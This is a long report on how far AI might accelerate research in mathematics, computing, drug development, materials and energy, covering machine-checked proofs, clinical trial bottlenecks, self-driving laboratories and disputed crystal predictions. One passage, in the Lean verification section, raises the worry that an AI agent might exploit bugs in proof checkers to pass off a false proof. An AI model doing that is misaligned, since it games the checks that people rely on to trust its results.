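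On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt, so people contributed mainly by posing the problems, often decades earlier, and selecting them. Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

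The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Three out of 722 is a small share, but the error shows how one mistake can spread when AI systems build on each other's results. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), and readers had to look for mistakes in the rest themselves.

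The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. A standard formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a much tighter limit on how far that estimate can be from the true count. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

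Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps:

- The volunteers started from a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, which experts in number theory had already examined.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in that file was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not an easier one that looked similar.
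- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, verified the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Nobody had to understand the argument or trust its author, so the checks can catch cheating as well as mistakes, provided the checkers are sound. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the two formally verified checkers, has not seen an agent try this without being told to. The Lean community now has 36 checkers, and a false proof would have to fool every checker its readers used.

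People contributed much more to this proof than to most of OpenAI's. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting, then steered the work towards another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the solution OpenAI had released in September.

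A human also guided Google DeepMind's result of 2 December, a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

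These cases suggest that expert direction still helped on some of the hardest problems, though they cannot show that it was necessary. In June, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that a mathematician solves a problem as part of a larger programme, whereas models "don't have broader agendas". The same gap remains in AI research, where models can solve problems but cannot yet reliably choose which ones to work on.

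Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks it will take years to distil the ideas. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the meantime, but people who want to apply the proof's methods elsewhere have to wait for an explanation or ask an AI system to apply them.

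AI can also help people check ordinary papers faster, though the results are less conclusive. Another mathematician's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's announcement, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### Computing

Progress in theoretical computer science has been just as fast. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of those choices. Some methods are faster than trying all 2^n combinations of *n* choices, but the hypothesis was that the time any method needs must still grow exponentially with *n*.

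In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. People contributed mostly by formulating the hypothesis beforehand and posting simpler proofs afterward. Those proofs appeared within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), so explaining a result does not always take years.

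Even a result this important may have little immediate effect outside its field. A method can be faster than any exponential one and still be too slow to use. If it took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, for example, a problem with 1,000 choices would need about 2^100 steps, which no computer could finish. Many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis and no longer show this, but that does not make anyone's software run faster. A narrow acceleration could produce extraordinary results but few new products for some time.

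Formal proofs about real programs have more direct uses. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Engineers once spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of a single operating system, but the seL4 proof covers far more of the program's behaviour. One of the new proofs shows only that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Someone also has to choose the right property to prove, because a program without memory errors can still do the wrong thing, and a proof checker cannot determine what its users wanted.

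### A century of progress in a decade?

Some people expect the effects to reach far beyond mathematics and computing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He called this the "compressed 21st century". His estimate allowed for delays from experiments. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, since many experiments take time and depend on earlier ones.

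William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a broader claim about technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They noted that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the thinking AI systems can supply was growing more than 500 times as fast as the human supply. They argued that once the AI supply rivals the human one, total research effort will grow so quickly that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

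If research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year, the next 100 years would contain roughly 1,240 times as much research as this year. Fitting it all into ten years would require average effort of about 124 times today's level. Many millions of AI researchers could conceivably supply that if research needed only thinking. But if experiments supply half of research effort and do not increase, labour would have to grow by a factor of 124², or more than 15,000. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough.

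The calculation also leaves out time. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps that cannot go faster take up no more than 10% of the original schedule. Mathematics can probably meet that condition. If trials, construction and approval take up half of a field's schedule, its speed could at most double, unless AI also shortened or eliminated some of those steps.

Both claims assume that AI would do some of this. Favaro and Clark also think that more powerful intelligence might speed up construction and make clinical trials more productive, but in 2026 they put more weight on the limits than Amodei had in 2024. They wrote that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen earlier than a constitution allows. They expect such bottlenecks to set the pace that most people experience, even if the laboratory "runs at the speed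 of compute".

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies forward by years or decades. They also warn that even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers would need supply chains for specialised materials, and both would have to comply with regulations. Cunningham and colleagues add that laws and public institutions may not keep up with a sudden acceleration, and that changing jobs or industries may cost people more if they have to do it quickly.

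The mathematical results of 2026 make it easier to believe that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade to fields that need little besides thinking. They are much weaker evidence about other fields, because proving a theorem doesn't require waiting for patients to respond to treatment or for power plants to be built. If AI does bring such a decade, progress will probably be very uneven, with far more than a century's worth in some fields and only a few extra years' worth in others.

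## How much faster could medicine advance?

AI could design molecules far faster than people do, but testing them in patients would still take as long as the body takes to respond. Getting from research to an approved drug takes 12 to 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026).

### The stages of making a drug

Researchers begin by choosing a *target*, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease. They design a molecule that acts on the target, then test the molecule in cells and animals. Next they test it in people, in three phases of trials. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the drug.

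The newsletter Deep Phenotype, in *Sources & Evidence*, uses a standard model from 2010 for the length of most stages. Discovery takes up the rest of OpenAI's figure of 12 to 15 years. The pass rates for Phases I and II are FDA figures from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and the Phase III rate is an average from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026).

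| Stage | Purpose | Typical length | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Find a target and design a molecule | 3–6 years | – |
| Final laboratory and animal tests | Check that it is safe enough to try in people | 1 year | – |
| Phase I | Test safety and dose in 20–100 people | 1.5 years | 70% |
| Phase II | Look for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients | 2.5 years | 33% |
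| Phase III | Confirm that it works in 300–3,000 patients | 2.5 years | 58% |
| Review and launch | Obtain approval and start selling | 1.5 years | – |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives 13%, so about one candidate in eight gets through all the trials. Published estimates of the share that win approval range from 7.9% to 13.8%. The 13% figure is on the optimistic side, because the FDA puts the Phase III pass rate at 25–30%, which would lower the total to about 6%.

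Companies also need a reliable way to produce the drug. They usually work on this during the trials, so it often adds little time, though a drug for hundreds of millions of people may need new factories.

AI has already sped up discovery. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cut the wait for a structure from months to minutes. OpenAI also cites Insilico Medicine, which reported using AI to find a target for a lung disease and choose a candidate molecule in 18 months.

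Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with four years for discovery and animal tests and eight for human trials and review. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes about two weeks and the whole process takes 8.04 years. This is only about 1.5 times faster overall, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the animal tests still take a year, the process is only about 1.3 times faster.

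AI can also help run the trials, but much of a trial is waiting. Deep Phenotype divides the nine years between choosing a candidate and selling it into 54 months of treating and observing patients, 26 of administration, 16 of regulatory review and 12 of final laboratory and animal tests. It estimates that AI could realistically remove 12 to 18 months, or 11–17% of the total. Even if AI eliminated all of the administration and the laboratory and animal tests, 70 of the 108 months would remain.

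### More candidates and fewer failures

These calculations understate what AI could do for medicine because they measure only how soon a single drug would arrive. AI could also increase the number of drugs that arrive, by supplying more candidates to test at the same time. If each has an independent 13% chance of getting through the trials, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.87^10, or 75%.

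That assumes the candidates succeed or fail independently. If all ten act on the same wrong target, they will probably all fail. Companies do tend to pursue the same targets, and about a quarter of the drug–target pairs in development in 2024 involved just 37 targets. The industry also already spends about $140 billion a year on trials, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, and ten times as many trials would need roughly ten times as many patients.

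Better candidates would produce more drugs from the same number of trials. Phase II offers the most room for improvement. A perfect pass rate there would triple the number of successful drugs, compared with a 1.7-fold increase for Phase III and a 1.4-fold increase for Phase I. Doubling the Phase II rate to 66% would raise the overall success rate from 13% to 27%, so companies would need fewer than four candidates for each success.

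Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, reports a similar result from a model that compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different stages. Higher success rates in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, helped most. Yet much AI work still goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data on binding.

If AI doubled the success rate and companies ran three times as many trials, six times as many new drugs would come out each year. But if trials and review still took eight years, patients would wait that long for the first of them. Shortening the wait depends much more on how trials work than increasing the number of drugs does.

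### How AI-designed drugs are doing

No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval when AIAIAI.FYI last checked in November 2026. The technology vendor IntuitionLabs cites an analysis of 117 AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I, but only eight had completed Phase II.

AI-discovered drugs have done well in Phase I, where 80–90% succeeded, according to a 2024 analysis that Dubach cites in *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. Passing Phase I mainly shows that a molecule is safe enough to keep testing, not that it works. In Phase II, about 40% succeeded. Combined with the usual Phase III rate, these figures would give an overall success rate of about 20%, compared with 13% for all drugs. But so few AI-discovered drugs have finished Phase II that their apparent advantage there could be due to chance.

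Insilico's rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both found the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and has no cure. In a small Phase II trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks. The trial was too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer. IntuitionLabs reports that the first Phase III patient received the drug in September 2026.

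Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is closer to approval. It beat an approved competitor in a Phase III trial in June 2026, and the FDA should decide in early 2027. But its inventors relied heavily on physics-based simulation, and other researchers had already shown that its target was good, so its success would be better evidence for computer-aided chemistry than for AI's ability to understand disease.

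Other results have been disappointing. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that a drug from Recursion proved safe in a mid-stage trial but showed little evidence of working. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

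Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, which succeeded in Phase III, uses AI to choose targets in each patient's tumour. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, point out that choosing these targets is a decision about an individual patient rather than the development of a new drug. They also cite *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review that Shaywitz co-wrote, which calls AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited".

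AI has stronger trial evidence in reading medical scans. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet*. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The researchers still had to wait for those cancers to appear, and learning whether fewer women died would take much longer.

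### Why promising drugs fail

Drugs fail mostly because they don't work well enough. Deep Phenotype cites a study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, of which 54% failed. Lack of effectiveness accounted for 57% of those failures and safety for 17%. A drug can seem ineffective because the trial was flawed or the molecule didn't reach the right tissue. But often the molecule does what its designers intended, and the target turns out not to control the disease.

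Daphne Koller, who runs the drug company insitro and wrote the essay that Deep Phenotype's figures come from, therefore thinks AI has made the most progress on the wrong part of the problem. According to Shaywitz, she compares AI-designed molecules to well-made keys for the wrong locks. Insitro has an interest in this view, but the evidence on the causes of failure comes from independent studies.

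AlphaFold could learn from proteins across all forms of life, because the physics of folding is largely the same everywhere. Diseases differ much more between species. The two most widely used mouse models of Alzheimer's reproduce only about 30% of the protein changes seen in people. An AI system trained on data from these mice might find treatments that work in mice but not in people.

Researchers are now building models of human cells. The Arc Institute trained its State model on about 170 million unaltered cells and more than 100 million that scientists had altered, for example with a drug. The altered cells came from only about 70 kinds of cell or experimental setting. People have roughly 19,400 protein-coding genes and several hundred cell types, so switching off each gene in each type would take around 10 million experiments. Existing data cover about 10,000 alterations, mostly in laboratory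 cell lines. Laboratory robots could fill some of the gap, but those experiments still wouldn't cover combinations of genes, different doses or interactions between organs.

Researchers may not need a complete model of a disease to develop drugs more successfully. Drugs whose targets have support from human genetics are about twice as likely to succeed as others, even when nobody understands the whole disease. AstraZeneca raised the share of its drug candidates that successfully completed Phase III from 4% to 19% by being stricter about targets, doses and patients. Because it did so without modern AI, doubling the industry's success rate seems possible.

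### Amodei's predictions and the replies

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gave specific predictions for his "compressed 21st century". Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI arriving, he expects medicine to be able to:

- prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases
- cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more
- prevent most genetic disease and Alzheimer's
- cure most mental illness
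- double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

Amodei says the list isn't rigorous and expects to be wrong about the details. Some of it goes beyond the trends he cites. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in fifty years, the low end of his range, and by 87% in a century. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but largely because fewer children died, and slowing ageing is a different problem.

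His main argument is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of biology's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. More intelligence might have removed most of that delay. But it would have done less to shorten the 11 years between the first demonstration of CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the first approved therapy in late 2023.

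Amodei expects trials to speed up as well, since many are slow only because the drugs barely work. The statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The COVID vaccines received approval in nine months. Amodei suggests that about a year per drug, with many drugs in parallel and a few attempts at each, would be fast enough for his timetable. If trials and review took eight years, a decade would allow only one attempt.

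Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials more plentiful, replied that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good rat model of the disease, and 84% of its Phase III trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are rare, so a trial must follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion.

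A drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need a smaller trial, so the example doesn't refute Amodei. But it shows that companies may not develop even promising drugs if it costs too much to prove they work. Better drug design would then help most with diseases where trials can show results quickly, such as some cancers.

Teslo also sees a circular problem. AI needs more data from people to design drugs that are almost certain to work, but much of that data comes from trials. More small, early trials would help, because researchers can learn from them without waiting for final proof that a drug works.

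### Could trials go faster?

Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring a *surrogate endpoint*, something that changes before the patient's health does, such as bone density instead of fractures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of blood cancers. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for these cancers, compared with about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours did. AI could help to find new surrogates, but researchers would still have to show that each one predicts the outcome patients care about. It took 12 years to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, partly because the data were scattered among companies.

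The News International's *AI-designed drug also slowed biological aging, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 43 patients taking rentosertib. After 12 weeks, six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age, all gave younger readings. If such clocks reliably predicted lifespan, a trial of an anti-ageing drug could take months instead of decades. But a drug might change what a clock measures without slowing ageing. Amodei recognises this problem and thinks reliable measures of ageing may be what the field needs most.

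Simulated patients could help companies avoid trials that are likely to fail. The start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and KSL reports that five of the first six were correct. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence. About 13 of every 100 candidates now succeed. If a simulation rejected half of the 87 failures and none of the successes, 23% of the drugs that went to trial would succeed. The drugs that passed the simulation would still need testing in people, especially if they worked in a way that the simulation's data didn't cover.

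Regulators could also make it easier to start trials. In Australia, most early trials need approval only from an ethics committee, and researchers just notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that patients start receiving drugs there about twice as quickly as in the United States. In autumn 2026, US health regulators announced their own measures to speed up trials. Faster review after trials finish would help less. The FDA has cut its average review from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so even instant decisions would save less than a year.

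Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic worries about the "very, very narrow pipes" that new drug candidates pass through. Widening them would take new rules and more hospitals, staff and willing patients. Primack and Rychlewski quote Bijan Salehizadeh, a healthcare investor who expects AI to handle statistics and paperwork but not the hard work of running a trial at hundreds of sites. More capable AI might do much of that coordination, but people would still have to give the treatments and take part in the trials.

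Some evidence would take years to gather even if trials were perfectly organised. Enrolling more patients can reveal a rare side effect sooner, but not one that takes ten years to appear. Regulators could approve a drug early and keep monitoring the people who take it. That may be a reasonable risk for someone with a fatal disease, but it is a harder choice for a healthy 40-year-old considering a pill to prevent Alzheimer's. A lifespan of 150 would take longest to confirm. Nobody alive today has reached 120, so even if the right drug existed now, nobody could reach 150 for more than 30 years.

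## How much faster could materials and energy technology advance?

Researchers do not need patients to test a new material, and they can often learn within days whether a recipe worked. Turning the material into a commercial product takes much longer, usually 10 to 20 years from the laboratory discovery, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025).

### From a predicted crystal to a product

The work starts with a list of candidate crystals. A crystal is a repeating arrangement of atoms, and researchers can calculate its energy before anyone has made it. They call a crystal stable if no mixture of other known or predicted compounds of the same elements has a lower energy. AI has made finding candidates very cheap. A conventional simulation of one crystal often takes days, according to *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), while a team led by the Toyota Research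 Institute spent about $2.50 on electricity for each compound its AI system identified.

A chemist then has to make the compound, often by mixing powders and heating them, and measure its structure and properties. If it looks useful, engineers have to adapt the recipe for large-scale production, because a method that makes one good gram may not make a uniform tonne at a reasonable price. Customers then test whether products containing the material last, a stage called qualification. Lithium cobalt oxide, for example, went into the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991, 11 years after researchers showed it would work.

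AI models are already much better at finding promising materials than at working out how to make them. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested seven models on finding electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help manufacturers stack memory on top of processors. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found an average of four new materials per run that looked good in simulations. Across all seven models, only one material had a plausible route for making it. *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* (Smit and Garcia, 2026) argues that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight, because materials data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

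### How a self-driving laboratory works

A *self-driving laboratory* is designed to speed up making and measuring materials. A model proposes a recipe, robots weigh and mix the ingredients, and instruments measure the product. Software interprets the measurements, and the model uses them to choose the next recipe. Many of these laboratories use *Bayesian optimisation* to choose. A statistical model predicts how well each untried recipe will do and how uncertain that prediction is, then selects recipes that are likely to do well or whose results would greatly improve its predictions.

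Choosing experiments well matters because nobody can try every combination. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) describes a mobile robot that searched for catalysts that use light to make hydrogen. It could adjust ten variables, and even three settings for each would give 3^10, or 59,049, possible recipes. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found catalysts six times as active as the ones it started with.

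The speedup varies a lot between systems. Brown and colleagues report a speedup of up to 100 times for a system that grows carbon nanotubes, but only three times for one that makes and tests electrodes. They warn that a single slow step can cancel most of the benefit, and suggest replacing slow measurements with quick ones that give similar results.

Heating samples limits the pace of a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) built it as a version of their earlier A-Lab for materials that air would spoil. The robots take 19 minutes to dispense the powders for a sample, 20 to mix them and 37 to grind the product for measurement, but heating takes 21 hours. Two furnaces hold six samples each, so the laboratory can make at most about 14 samples a day, however quickly the AI system plans them. More furnaces would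 raise that number, but they wouldn't speed up a series of experiments in which each depends on the previous result.

The laboratory made 352 samples while looking for solids that conduct lithium ions and could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. GPT-5 proposed most of the recipes. Of the first 75 samples that the AI agents proposed, one had both the right structure and good conductivity, compared with four of the last 75. If the agents had learned nothing, there would still have been about an 18% chance that at least four of these five successes would fall in the last 75. The threshold for good conductivity was also low, since typical liquid electrolytes conduct ions roughly 200 times as well.

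People still keep these laboratories running and set the direction of the research. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

Building such a laboratory can take a research group years, but AI may shorten that too. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop the robot skills and workflow for making quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and tested 96 mixtures at once. Researchers set the goal and approved the plans, and the mixtures still needed eight hours at 60 °C.

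### GNoME and A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, an AI system for predicting crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* reported 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in an existing database. Only 381,000 still counted as stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. Further discoveries could show that some of those are not stable either.

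On the same day, the A-Lab team reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions, which the team had cross-checked against Google DeepMind's data. If both results had held up, AI could have predicted hundreds of thousands of new materials and robots could have made more than two a day.

Chemists soon disputed that the compounds were new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the A-Lab's products one by one and concluded that none were new. Their main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. The predictions gave every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two similar elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. About two-thirds of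 the supposed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

The other objection was to how the A-Lab identified its products. A laboratory shines X-rays at a powder and compares the resulting pattern with the one expected from the target material. Many different structures can give almost the same pattern, so a good match is weak evidence unless someone has ruled out known compounds and mixtures of them. Leeman and colleagues found the automated analysis too unreliable to do this.

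A simple check might have caught the problem. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a program that compared the A-Lab's 43 reported products, including two that needed human help, with a database of known crystals and found close matches for all of them within seconds. Two of the 43 had the same composition as a known crystal.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team clarified in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction system, not necessarily to science. They re-examined the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 products and found four inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the system's training data by mistake, which left 36 successes out of 57 targets.

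Even this count is generous because, as *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out, it includes partly disordered versions of the targets. The A-Lab is therefore good evidence that robots can plan and carry out syntheses quickly, but almost no evidence that they can discover materials at that rate.

Google DeepMind stood by its claims, telling 404 Media that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the materials GNoME predicted. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the predictions with the main database of known crystals and found 17 that researchers had recently made. That database is incomplete, so the true number may well be higher, but even 1,000 would be less than 0.3% of the 381,000 predicted materials.

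The predictions also go beyond familiar chemistry. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) examined 5,000 of the crystals Google DeepMind released. More than 96% used a combination of elements that did not appear in any formula added to the crystal database since 1980. Some of these combinations may yield real materials that nobody has tried to make, while others may be missing because they don't form compounds. The 5,000 were a selected sample, so the full set could be less unusual.

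### How many predictions hold up?

Other groups have since run into the same problems. To demonstrate its MatterGen system, Microsoft had an apparently new compound made from the system's design. *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* argues that the compound was already in MatterGen's training data, and Di Gianluca and colleagues note that chemists first made the disordered form in 1971. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025), Prein, O'Leary and colleagues made seven of 16 predicted compounds in three days, but six of the seven were already known.

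Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran the most careful recent test. They took 34 predicted compounds from three large databases, melted the ingredients together, and counted a compound as a success only if its atoms were ordered. Eight formed, either in the predicted structure or in another ordered one. Researchers had already reported three of the eight, and two more were close to earlier reports. The remaining three, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were completely new.

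Three new compounds out of 34 is a success rate of 9%. If that rate held for GNoME's 381,000 crystals, which is a big assumption, more than 30,000 of them would be real and new. A laboratory that made 14 samples a day would need about 75 years to try all 381,000 once. A hundred such laboratories could do it in nine months, so checking the whole list is conceivable.

Choosing targets better could make this much cheaper. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, were stable according to one of the databases, and would not shake apart through their own vibrations. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 targets did. The team noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds. Selection also mattered greatly in earlier studies. One team that stayed within a well-understood chemical family made 15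 of its 16 predicted compounds, while another, which looked at sulphides and selenides, made none of its 15.

None of these tests measured whether the new compounds were useful. A metal made of platinum, zirconium and silicon may have no application, and any compound that has one must still go through scale-up and qualification. AI therefore seems more likely to give engineers many more materials to choose from than to bring any one of them to market ten times sooner.

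### Inventing and building energy technology

Better energy designs could come quickly, but power plants also need sites, permits, workers and connections to the grid. The times in this table are rough and mostly reflect American experience.

| Technology | Design and control problems | Building and approval | Time for building and approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | Electrolytes, electrodes, charging methods | Customers' tests, factories | 3–6 years |
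| Solar | Efficient cells that last | Construction, grid connection | About 1 year to build, often 5 with the wait for a connection |
| Nuclear fission | Fuels, alloys, simpler reactors | Licensing, construction | 2–4 years to license, 5–11 or more to build |
| Fusion | Plasma control, magnets, wall materials | Demonstration machines, then power plants | Probably a decade or more |

Batteries should benefit most from faster research, because they are small and researchers can test many at once. AI can also shorten the tests. In 2020 researchers from Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute compared 224 ways to charge a battery quickly. Their system predicted each battery's lifetime from its first charging cycles, so they didn't have to wait for it to wear out. They found the best methods in 16 days, instead of the more than 500 that full tests would have taken. Such predictions can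 fail for a new kind of battery that wears out differently, so carmakers still run long tests before using one.

Production is harder to speed up. The Swedish company Northvolt had customers, billions of dollars and a well-understood type of battery, but it could not get its first large factory to produce enough good cells. It went bankrupt in 2025. AI could help find the causes of defects, but it can only learn from a factory that someone has already built.

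In solar power, the main design problem is durability. Ordinary panels turn about 22–24% of sunlight into electricity, and silicon alone cannot go much above 29%. Adding a layer of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs different colours of light, has taken laboratory cells above 34%. Self-driving laboratories already work on perovskite cells. One, described by Brown and colleagues, adjusted ten variables to reach an efficiency above 23% with perovskite alone. But perovskites break down in heat and moisture, and buyers expect a panel to last 25 years. A standard test keeps panels hot and damp for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. It can reveal a bad panel, but passing doesn't prove that a new kind of panel will last for decades.

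Better panels would not get solar farms connected to the grid any sooner. By 2024 the world's factories could make roughly twice as many panels as people were installing. A typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. AI could shorten part of that wait by speeding up the simulations engineers have to run to see how each new plant would affect the grid. The wait can be far longer where the grid needs a new transmission line. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years getting approval.

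Nuclear fission depends least on new ideas, because reactors have produced electricity since the 1950s. AI could help design simpler reactors and write the thousands of pages in a licence application. New fuels and alloys would take longer, because researchers have to leave samples in a working reactor for years to see how radiation damages them.

The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. The reactors started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original cost. Since 2025 an executive order has required American regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months, which would have saved Vogtle a little over two years out of fifteen. Faster construction could save more time. China often builds a reactor in five to seven years, which suggests that American delays come partly from inexperience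 and poor management rather than physical limits.

### Fusion

Fusion has more unsolved design problems, so AI could help more. The most common type of fusion machine, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold plasma away from its walls. Plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their atoms, and it can escape control within milliseconds. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI system in a simulator and then let it control all 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used AI to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it.

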